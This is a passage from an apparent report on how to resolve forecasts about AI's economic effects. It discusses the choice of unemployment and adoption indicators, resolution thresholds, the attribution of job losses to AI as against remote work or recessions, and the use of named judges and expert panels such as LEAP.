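| Labor-force participation | BLS, from the same household survey | Same day | Small; new population estimates can shift the level each January |
| Young workers in exposed occupations | No official series; researchers use BLS survey files or payroll records | Weeks for the survey files, months for most studies | Whenever researchers change the ages or the job list |
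| GDP growth | Bureau of Economic Analysis | About a month after the quarter ends | Twice within two months, then yearly; a quarter's annualized rate eventually moves by about a point on average |
| Productivity growth | BLS | Five or six weeks after the quarter ends | About a month later, then whenever GDP changes |
| Work hours assisted by AI | Bick and colleagues | Five weeks after the quarter ended, for mid-2026 | Large between versions of the study |
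| AI company revenue | The companies | Within weeks of the quarter's end if listed; irregular leaks if private | Rare for audited figures, common for leaks |
| AI's use of electricity | The Energy Information Administration for total use; researchers estimate AI's share | About two months for the total | Estimates of AI's share vary with the method |

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for one and have looked for work in the past four weeks, so it leaves out those who have stopped looking. Take a labor force of 170 million with 4% unemployment, as before, and suppose that 10.2 million people lose their jobs. If they all keep looking, the rate rises to 10%. If half of them stop looking, it rises to only about 7%, and labor-force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, falls by about two points. Anyone using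 the unemployment rate should therefore also record participation. Participation alone is not enough, because it also falls when people retire or go back to college.

An indicator that follows a forecast's wording literally can match its meaning less well. Amodei's quoted words were "20% of people don't have jobs". When he said this, about 40% of Americans aged 16 and over had no job, most of them retired, studying or looking after a home. Among those aged 25 to 54, the share was close to 20%. On one literal reading, his prediction had come true years before he made it, so the unemployment rate matches his meaning better.

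To choose which jobs to track for young workers, researchers often use exposure scores, which rate occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers about their tasks and found that such scores explained only about half of the variation in who used AI. A list based on the scores will therefore include some jobs in which few people use AI and omit others in which many do. Sampling error also makes estimates for small groups less reliable. In Bick and colleagues' data on scientists, the share of hours that AI assisted went from 3.1% to 1.3% to 3.9% in three consecutive quarters, although scientists' actual use almost certainly did not change that much.

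GDP has a different problem. It includes data center construction and equipment purchases, so AI can raise growth before anyone gets useful work from it. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman, who estimated that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025. Productivity, or output per hour worked, is the better indicator for a forecast that AI will make workers more productive. However, the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* warns that gains may not show up in the statistics immediately. By the second quarter of 2026, workers said AI was saving them 2.2% of their hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, but saved time does not raise output if workers spend it on a longer break.

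The share of work hours assisted by AI could stall just as AI's effects became large, even though it looks like the most direct measure. Workers report in the survey how many days they used AI and pick a range for how long they were "actively using it". Bick and colleagues turn those ranges into a lower and an upper bound and publish the midpoint. A program that runs unattended adds nothing to this figure. If it does the whole job and the employer dismisses the worker, her hours drop out of the count.

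Revenue and electricity use measure how much AI people buy and run, so they are poor evidence of its effects on people's lives. Journalists often report a private company's revenue as a run rate, usually the latest month multiplied by twelve. If sales grow by 10% a month throughout the year, the December run rate is 60% higher than the company's actual revenue for that year. Electricity use can fall when chips become more efficient, even if people rely on AI more.

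### How the cut-off changes the answer

Guive Assadi's unemployment forecast is one of the best-formed statements on jessicata's list, but it is ambiguous about whether the rate must exceed 10% in every one of the six months or only on average. The ambiguity matters because the two readings give different results when applied to past data. The table uses the BLS's seasonally adjusted figures.

| Rule | 1982–83 | 2009–10 | 2020 |
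|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% or more in any month | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10.0% in any month | Yes | Yes as first published, no after revision | Yes |
| Above 10.0% in each of six months running | Yes, for ten months | No | No, only four months |
| Average above 10.0% over six months | Yes | No | Yes, 10.9% from April to September |

In 2009 even the choice between "10% or more" and "above 10%" mattered. The BLS first reported an unemployment rate of 10.2% for October and later revised it to exactly 10.0%. A bet on "above 10%" would have paid out that November but would lose on today's figures. So the question should say whether it uses the first release or the figure as it stands on a given date. It should also specify the seasonally adjusted rate, since the unadjusted rate was 10.6% in January 2010, when the adjusted rate was already below 10%.

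The table yields two questions about Amodei's warning, one lenient and one strict. The lenient question is whether the BLS, in its first release for any month from June 2025 to May 2030, will report a seasonally adjusted unemployment rate of 10.0% or more. The strict question is whether the rate will exceed 10.0% for six consecutive months within that period, which means the run must start by December 2029. If unemployment first passed 10% in January 2030, only five eligible months would remain, so the warning would meet only the lenient test.

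A six-month average above 10% would make a fairer main question than either, because one unusual month will rarely satisfy it and one month at 9.9% will not make it fail. The grader can publish the answers to the other two beside it without extra work. None of these rules identifies a cause, and in 2020 three of the four were met because of a pandemic, not AI.

Grading the claim about entry-level jobs takes more decisions. The household survey has no "entry-level" category, so most people use age instead, which includes a 24-year-old manager and leaves out a 45-year-old starting again as a junior bookkeeper. "White-collar" is just as hard to define, because the BLS's broad group of professional occupations includes nurses and schoolteachers, and its sales and office group includes supermarket cashiers. Finally, the grader has to choose a baseline date from which to count the loss.

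Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list of office occupations employed 4 million people aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, 3.5 million in May 2025, when Amodei gave his warning, and 1.9 million in May 2030. The loss is 52.5% if measured from November 2022, which would make Amodei right that half of the jobs would go, but 46% if measured from May 2025, which would make him wrong. Adding 1.5 million young nurses and teachers, whose numbers have not changed, reduces the loss since May 2025 to 32%. If the grader instead widens the age range to 22–29, and employment in that group has fallen from 9 million to 6.3 million, the loss is 30%.

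The baseline should be May 2025, so that jobs lost before the forecast don't count toward it. A workable question is whether average employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in a fixed, published list of office occupations will be at least 50% lower in the year to May 2030 than in the year to May 2025. The question uses yearly averages because the BLS survey covers about 60,000 households and would include only about a thousand of these workers. With so few, chance alone could move a single month's count by 6% or more in either direction.

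A cut-off also hides near misses. Losses of 46% and 2% both resolve as "no", though the first would be far worse for young graduates. The grader should publish the measured figure along with the yes or no.

Matthew Barnett's forecast that US GDP growth would not "surpass 15% for any year in 2025-2029" is less sensitive to wording, because growth is usually 2% or 3% and no plausible revision would lift it past his cut-off. He did not say whether he meant growth before or after adjusting for inflation. That would have mattered only once since the Second World War, in 1951, when GDP grew by nearly 16% in current dollars but only about 8% after inflation. It also matters that he specified growth over a year rather than a quarter. In the third quarter of 2020 the economy grew at an annualized rate of about 35% as businesses reopened, although it shrank over the year as a whole.

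Barnett also did not expect labor-force participation to fall "by more than 50% from its current level" by 2029. The phrase "from its current level" suggests a relative drop, so participation would have to fall from about 62% to below 31%, not to the 12% that subtracting 50 percentage points would give. His remark that *AI 2027* would look "~correct based on vibes" fails the clairvoyant test, because even someone who could see the future would need to know whose impression counts.

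### When the survey question changes

A carefully worded forecast question can still fail if the publisher changes its measurement. Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has asked American businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it runs every two weeks. It first asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. By that measure the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, an American think tank. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". The share jumped to about 17% and was about 18% at the end of the year.

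Few firms had taken up AI in those weeks. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to companies that were already using AI in marketing, administration or finance and could now report it. A forecaster who had bet in mid-2025 that the survey would show at least 15% of firms using AI by the end of the year would have won because the wording changed. The old series had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, and at that pace it would have taken more than another year to reach 15%.

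A grader also cannot convert one series into the other with a simple multiplier. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the new wording raised the reported share by 159% in manufacturing but by only 47% in professional services. A multiplier taken from European surveys is even less accurate. In those surveys, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European relationship to the American figure of 7% for early 2025 and got 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found when it asked firms. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* records that a government shutdown also stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, leaving a gap around the change in wording.

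Forecasters can use the new series if they treat it as a new baseline. The share ranged between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The series may change before 2030. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that the bureau was consulting in September 2026 on further revisions to the survey, including its coverage of AI.

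A forecaster also has to specify whether the percentage is of firms or of workers. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when they weighted firms by number of employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, and they use AI more than small firms do. Allen compares two other surveys from November 2025. In one, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. The other, a survey of senior executives, found that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI in some form.

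The forecast "most of American business will use AI by 2030" was already true in 2025 according to the executives' survey, but far from true according to the Census Bureau's. Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of firms that use AI, and the workers' survey the best for the share of people who use it at work. He treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools.

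### When the baseline moves

LEAP's question about work hours shows how revisions can spoil a forecast after it is made. The panel estimated what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Murphy and colleagues named a future edition of the St. Louis Fed study as the source for resolving the question. Respondents saw a starting value of 2.0% for September 2024, and the institute's announcement called the median forecast of 18% for 2030 a ninefold increase. The institute's paper gives the starting value as 4.1%, which makes the increase a little over fourfold.

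Both starting values come from different versions of the same study. Bick and Blandin's early version estimated the assisted share of hours at 1% to 5%, and a later one by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) estimated it at 1% to 7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that they based their 2.0% on an earlier version, and that a newer one has a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The question's background text gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4% and described 2.0% as the average, although the midpoint of that range is 3.35%.

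The right figure for AI's share of work hours in late 2024 is 4.1%, because it matches the series the economists now publish. By the second quarter of 2026, that series had reached 6.3%, an increase of about half. Starting from 2.0%, which is not consistent with that series, would wrongly suggest that the share had tripled.

The forecast itself is harder to correct, because an answer of 18% doesn't show whether the panelist expected use to grow ninefold or to rise by 16 points. On the corrected scale, the answer should have been 37% in the first case and 20% in the second. A question can limit this problem by specifying a version of the data. The St. Louis Fed keeps past versions of economic series in its ALFRED archive, and ALFRED's *Real-Time Population Survey* page shows that this series is included.

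The institute planned for the possibility that the study may stop. In August 2026 the St. Louis Fed's site listed no next release date for at least one of the study's series. If no new edition appears, the institute will choose a similar study, using criteria such as national coverage and whether it measures work hours. If no acceptable study exists, the panel will estimate the current value itself. The first fallback is weak because reputable surveys of AI use in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, so the result could depend on which study the institute chose. The second is weaker because the panel would supply the number used to score its own forecasts.

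The institute wrote a better fallback for a question about how many American adults use AI for companionship daily. If no suitable poll appears in the year before the deadline, the institute will survey at least 1,000 adults itself, copying the earlier wording as closely as possible. A new survey costs money, but it repeats the measurement instead of asking people for their opinions about the result.

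Even the unemployment rate needs a fallback. The 2025 shutdown also stopped the household survey, so the BLS never published a rate for October 2025, which falls inside the window for Amodei's warning. A rule that requires six consecutive months should state that a missing month neither counts toward the run nor breaks it. If the BLS permanently stops publishing the rate, forecasters should use the official successor it names. If it names none, they should use an independent survey, agreed on in advance, that has the same definition of unemployment.

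## Separating AI's effect from other causes

A recession unrelated to AI could satisfy any of the unemployment rules for Amodei's warning. Grading the warning as he meant it requires attribution, which means establishing how much of a change AI caused.

### Why the raw number can mislead

Recessions are the most obvious alternative cause, but several slower changes also overlapped with the spread of generative AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. Many office workers kept working from home after the pandemic, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners who need supervision. The population is also aging, so labor-force participation would fall even without AI. When Karger and colleagues asked experts to assume very rapid AI progress, the experts expected participation to fall from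 62% to 55% by 2050 and attributed about half of that drop to AI.

An indicator can also stay flat while AI has a large effect. Suppose AI eliminates 1.7 million American jobs in a year when 1.7 million more people than usual retire. If the displaced workers fill the retirees' jobs, unemployment stays at about 4%. New jobs elsewhere, such as building data centers, can hide losses in the same way.

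Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, puts US unemployment at 4.1%, which is half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out but lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999. A rate this low is good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. But AI could have caused none of the half-point rise, all of it, or a larger rise that other forces partly offset.

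A question writer therefore has to choose between asking about the unemployment rate and asking about AI's share of the rise. A question about the rate is easy to resolve, because the BLS publishes it and both sides will accept it, but the rate also reflects every other cause of unemployment. The warning was about AI's share, but no agency publishes that figure and economists disagree about how to estimate it.

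Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) proposes stronger government measures as AI disrupts the labor market more severely. Its main trigger is the overall unemployment rate, not adjusted for other causes, with one set of measures at about 5% and another at about 10%. The framework uses this rate because it is widely understood and regularly measured. That makes sense for income support, since people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need money too. But it would be a poor way to grade forecasts of AI's effect, because a forecaster would get credit for unemployment caused by a recession.

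### Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs

Most attempts to isolate AI's effect compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones. Researchers first give each occupation an exposure score. In one widely used set of scores, a task counts toward the total if generative AI could at least halve the time it takes. They then sort occupations into fifths, from least to most exposed, and choose a date for the arrival of generative AI, usually November 2022. Finally, they measure how employment changed in each group after that date and subtract one change from the other:

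estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs.

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before 2022.

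The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses ADP payroll records from a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

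The 19% measures the fall in employment in exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, not the number of jobs lost. A graduate who becomes a care assistant instead of a junior analyst widens this gap even though she is working, because she lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%. The 19% also isn't comparable with Amodei's warning about half of all entry-level office jobs, which seems to mean an actual fall. Employment in exposed jobs actually fell by 11%, and part of that fall came before his warning.

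By the simple comparison above, the gap grew by four points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The first version of the study, published in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13%, but that figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm, so it can't be compared directly with the 19%.

Young workers' employment in the most and least exposed occupations did not move together before 2022. During the pandemic, it rose by about 13 points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, then fell back. Something other than generative AI can therefore move the gap by more than half its present size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. A simple rebound would have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years. A rebound is therefore unlikely to explain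 the decline, but another lasting change that began at about the same time might.

They also tested some other possible causes by adjusting for them. The table gives the estimated percentage-point shortfall in job growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
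| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes these estimates, but the measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Adjusting for education changes the estimates far more. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

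The effect of adjusting for education has two plausible explanations. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates' prospects. Or AI may be good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The two are hard to separate in the data because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

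Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, partly because the bureau revised how it weights the survey. The evidence for a decline among young workers is therefore stronger for the office industries that Amodei was talking about than for the whole economy.

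### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that comparisons like this one can mistake the effect of remote work for that of AI. Occupations that suit remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and janitors are near the bottom. Lambert and Schindler analyzed 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

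The researchers estimated how AI exposure and remote-work exposure related to the junior share of new hires, first separately and then together. Separately, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in that share, and the same increase in remote-work exposure with a fall of 1.69 points. Estimating them together in effect compares occupations that are equally suited to remote work but differ in AI exposure, and vice versa. The fall associated with AI exposure then shrank to 0.41 points, while the fall associated with remote-work exposure shrank only to 1.42.

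If the AI scores were less accurate than the remote-work scores, the analysis might attribute AI's effect to remote work. To test this, Lambert and Schindler simulated a world in which AI caused the whole decline and added errors to the AI scores. Even when the errors were as large as the real variation, the misattribution rate was only 4.8%. They also checked actual remote work and found that junior hiring fell by about a point more at firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 than at similar firms that had not. They could not run the same test for AI because they had no comparable data on which firms used it.

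Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, reached a similar conclusion by studying different outcomes. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that he found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work than among those in other occupations, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replicated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP records and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They think the two teams' results differ because of the data. ADP's payroll records cover only its clients, while résumé sites overrepresent office workers. The teams also define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by job title and work history. Neither has shown that its data better represent the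 whole labor market.

The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. But Lambert and Schindler date the sharp break in the junior share of hires to late 2022, so the timing is less decisive than he suggests.

Deming also suggests that remote work made it easier for AI to take over junior tasks. If so, there may be no single correct figure for AI's share. Suppose a firm cuts 100 junior posts, but would have kept them all if either AI or remote work had not existed. Each cause then accounts for all 100 cuts when the comparison is a world without that cause. Anyone asking about AI's share should therefore specify the comparison, and the natural one is a world that is the same except for generative AI.

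### Comparing users with non-users

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, which may differ from how people use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in eleven highly exposed occupations such as accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after November 2022. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Differences between users and non-users can be attributed to chatbots only if the two groups would have fared alike without them.

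Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar non-users. But pay records showed the same gap before ChatGPT existed, so a survey taken only in 2024 would have made it look like an effect of AI. After November 2022, the researchers found no average effect on earnings or hours and could rule out one larger than 2%. They found the same decline in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations as in the United States, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

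That result is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots had directly replaced young workers by the end of 2024. It is less informative about 2026, because AI systems have since become much better at finishing long tasks without help. The comparison would also miss any effect shared by firms with and without chatbots. If managers stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, both kinds of firm might cut back equally, and the estimated effect would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept". They consider it small because the eleven occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, but beginners' hours and earnings could still have fallen within that total.

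The ADP records do not identify firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not run the Danish test. Instead, they compared American states by how much they used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states that used Claude most, and by less in the states that used it least. This is consistent with an AI effect, but the states that use AI most may also have the most remote work.

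### Wages, occupations and unemployment

Karger and colleagues summarize two studies that looked for AI's effects elsewhere. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Steady wages are only weak evidence against an AI effect. Weaker demand for workers would normally reduce wages as well as jobs, but pay adjusts slowly, and a firm's average wage rises when it stops hiring low-paid beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

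Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the occupational mix, or the share of workers in each kind of job, was broadly stable. This is evidence against large shifts between occupations, but it provides little information about beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even a steep fall in their employment would hardly change the mix.

In July 2026, Lichtenberg reported a finding by Peter McCrory of Anthropic that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. However, McCrory found that hiring of young people in jobs highly exposed to AI had weakened over the previous year. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reassuring the public about jobs, but his finding also undercuts what the company's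 chief executive has said.

Unemployment rates by occupation leave out people who have never worked, because the BLS classifies unemployed people by their last job. A hiring freeze could therefore keep thousands of graduates out of accounting while the unemployment rate for accountants stayed the same.

Many of these findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Junior hiring in exposed office jobs can fall while wages, the occupational mix and national unemployment barely change. Researchers disagree mainly about the cause, and their conclusions depend on which workers they compare and how they measure exposure. On the evidence so far, AI probably accounts for some of the decline in junior hiring, but nobody has established how much. None of these studies shows that AI has noticeably raised national unemployment.

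### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

One way to estimate AI's effect on jobs is to count the cuts that employers attribute to it. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts and the reasons companies give for them. For 2025 it counted about 1.2 million cuts, of which companies attributed about 55,000 to AI. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year, so announced cuts are only a small part of the total.

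The count may be too high because executives have reasons to blame AI. Investors may prefer a company that is adopting new technology to one that is losing customers or hired too many people. The count may instead be too low because other executives want to avoid a backlash. When New York State added a checkbox about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, no employer ticked it in the first few months.

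Even one company's explanation for job cuts can be hard to classify. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce. In October, Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in a message that mentioned AI, but Jassy then said that AI was not really the reason. A grader counting job cuts attributed to AI could include all 14,000 or exclude them all.

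Counting layoffs also misses jobs that firms never fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. An employer could halve its junior staff over several years without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Layoffs may still contribute, since a study of unemployment claims in California by Hyman and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees. Even so, the number of AI layoffs is weak evidence for or against Amodei's warning.

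### Writing the cause into the question

The most practical solution is to ask about the raw number and the cause separately, and to fix the method for judging the cause before anyone knows the outcome. The resolution criteria should name the data source, the list of exposed occupations, the starting date and any adjustments, and someone has to agree in advance to do the calculation. The criteria should also state the formula rather than refer to a future study's headline result, because researchers change their preferred measure, as the move from 13% to 19% shows.

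A rule for judging the unemployment half of Amodei's warning could require a six-month average unemployment rate above 10% and an estimate that AI caused at least half of the fall in employment since May 2025. The estimate should use employment by occupation rather than unemployment by occupation, which omits graduates who never found a first job.

Suppose half of all workers are in more exposed occupations, and total employment falls by 6%, about enough to raise unemployment from 4% to 10%. If employment falls by 7% in the more exposed half and 5% in the other, the two-point difference applies to only half of the workforce, so the method attributes one of the six points to AI and the claim fails. If the declines are instead 10% and 2%, the method attributes four of the six points to AI and the claim succeeds.

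Fixing the method in advance prevents either side from picking a favorable study afterwards, but the method can become outdated. A 2025 list of exposed occupations might classify warehouse work as less exposed, and robots might take over much of that work by 2030. The job losses would make the less exposed group do worse and reduce the estimate of AI's effect. Updating the list would solve this but let the grader influence the result. A compromise is to calculate the result with both the original list and the latest version from the same publisher, and to record the cause as undetermined if the two lists lead to different conclusions.

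A more serious weakness is that the comparison works worst when AI's effects are very large. If millions of office workers lost their jobs, they would spend less in restaurants and shops, and waiters and cashiers would lose their jobs too. AI would have caused those losses, but the method would count them as part of a general downturn. Some displaced office workers would also compete for jobs less exposed to AI, which could push the estimate in either direction. At 20% unemployment, the top of Amodei's range, hardly any group of workers would be unaffected enough to serve as a comparison.

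## Settling claims that no statistic measures

Amodei's warning concerns things that governments count, but no agency publishes figures for scientific importance or social upheaval. No data release will therefore settle whether AI has made significant discoveries or whether the world has been "rattled to its foundation", as Daniel Faggella predicted. People can still settle such claims if they agree on a method in advance. They can name a judge, put the question to a panel, place AI on a scale of past technologies, or replace the claim with several narrower questions with measurable answers.

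### A named judge

Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician who posts as littmath, will settle Michael Druggan's $1,000 bet about interesting mathematics. Druggan collects the money if Litt's verdict at the end of 2030 is yes, and pays if it is no. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) says Litt is generally seen as a skeptic who pushes back on hype.

Because the bettors named Litt as the judge, they didn't have to define "interesting", which mathematicians could argue about for years. A single judge costs almost nothing and works well when the subject is narrow and both sides trust the same expert. But the bet now depends on what Litt will say, so anyone forecasting it has to study his taste as well as the mathematics.

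Litt's remarks so far favor Druggan. He told the research group Epoch AI that it was odd how few "mildly interesting" conjectures AI had resolved, but added that such results were arguably starting to appear. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a podcast page from the investment firm a16z, lists an AI's autonomous solution to the Erdős unit distance problem among the results he finds impressive. The problem is to find how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A result that impresses Litt is presumably also interesting, so he would probably say yes today. The bet stays open because only his answer on the final day counts.

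The terms don't cover what happens if Litt is ill, refuses to answer or says "only with human help". Neither payment is due unless he says something. His standards could also rise. If AI proves new theorems every week by 2030, a result that impressed him in 2026 may look routine.

Another bet limits that drift by tying the standard to papers from a single year. In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, bet Litt that by March 2030 AI would be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. According to Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, the AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance, on a computing budget of $100,000 per paper. Litt must compare the AI's work with the 2025 papers even if mathematicians expect more of AI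 by 2030.

Litt describes the terms differently. In his account, quoted by Marginal Revolution, the papers must match "the best few papers published in 2025", and the deadline is "by 2030". The *Annals* publishes dozens of papers a year, so an AI could match a typical one and still fall short of the best few. The two men need to agree on a single text before the deadline.

Litt is also both the judge and a party to the bet. He gave Besiroglu 3:1 odds, so he risks three dollars to win one and needs a 75% chance of being right to break even. That gives him a financial reason to rule against the AI. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose, which is good evidence that he will judge honestly, but most bettors would be safer with an outsider. The parties to the bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* planned to settle it themselves, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz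 agreed to decide only if they disagreed. Bettors can also name a substitute judge and ask for written reasons.

### A panel vote

Suppose 60% of qualified mathematicians would call a certain AI result important. One mathematician chosen at random will say yes 60% of the time. A majority of a random panel of nine will say yes about 73% of the time, and a majority of a random panel of 101 about 98%. A large panel therefore makes the verdict depend less on who judges, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the field shares. Panels suit questions on which experts reasonably differ and which matter to more people than the two bettors.

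The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP is a standing panel of this kind. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a verified record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Since June 2025 it has sent out a survey of five or six questions roughly every month, and it repeats some questions yearly to see how views change. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

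The experts who replied differed somewhat from those the institute invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. When the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, the overall results barely changed.

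The institute resolves LEAP's questions with published data or independent research where it can. Where no data exist, the panel estimates the value, as it would for work hours. For questions that nobody can check, the institute scores forecasters against one another.

Some questions are about the panel's own opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. This definition leaves the voters less to decide than the question "Is this AGI?" would.

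A small panel can also settle one part of a question. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Clay institute decides whether someone has found a solution. If people found it with AI's help, five specialists vote on whether the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have been possible without the AI. They don't have to judge whether the problem matters, because mathematicians chose the seven for their importance in 2000.

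### Why 23% of a panel is not a 23% chance

In LEAP's first survey, the researchers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. They plan to ask the panel in December 2030 which one fits best, and they asked panelists to predict the percentage who would choose each. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". But when Murphy and colleagues first released their paper in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

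Panelists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Likewise, a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 23% for "rapid" if she is sure that 23 out of 100 colleagues will read the scenarios differently and vote for it.

Let p be the chance of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that will vote "rapid" if it happens, and b the share that will do so if it doesn't. Then

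expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Four panelists with very different beliefs can all arrive at 23%:

| Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share voting "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share voting "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any | 23% | 23% |
| 10% | 68% | 18% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

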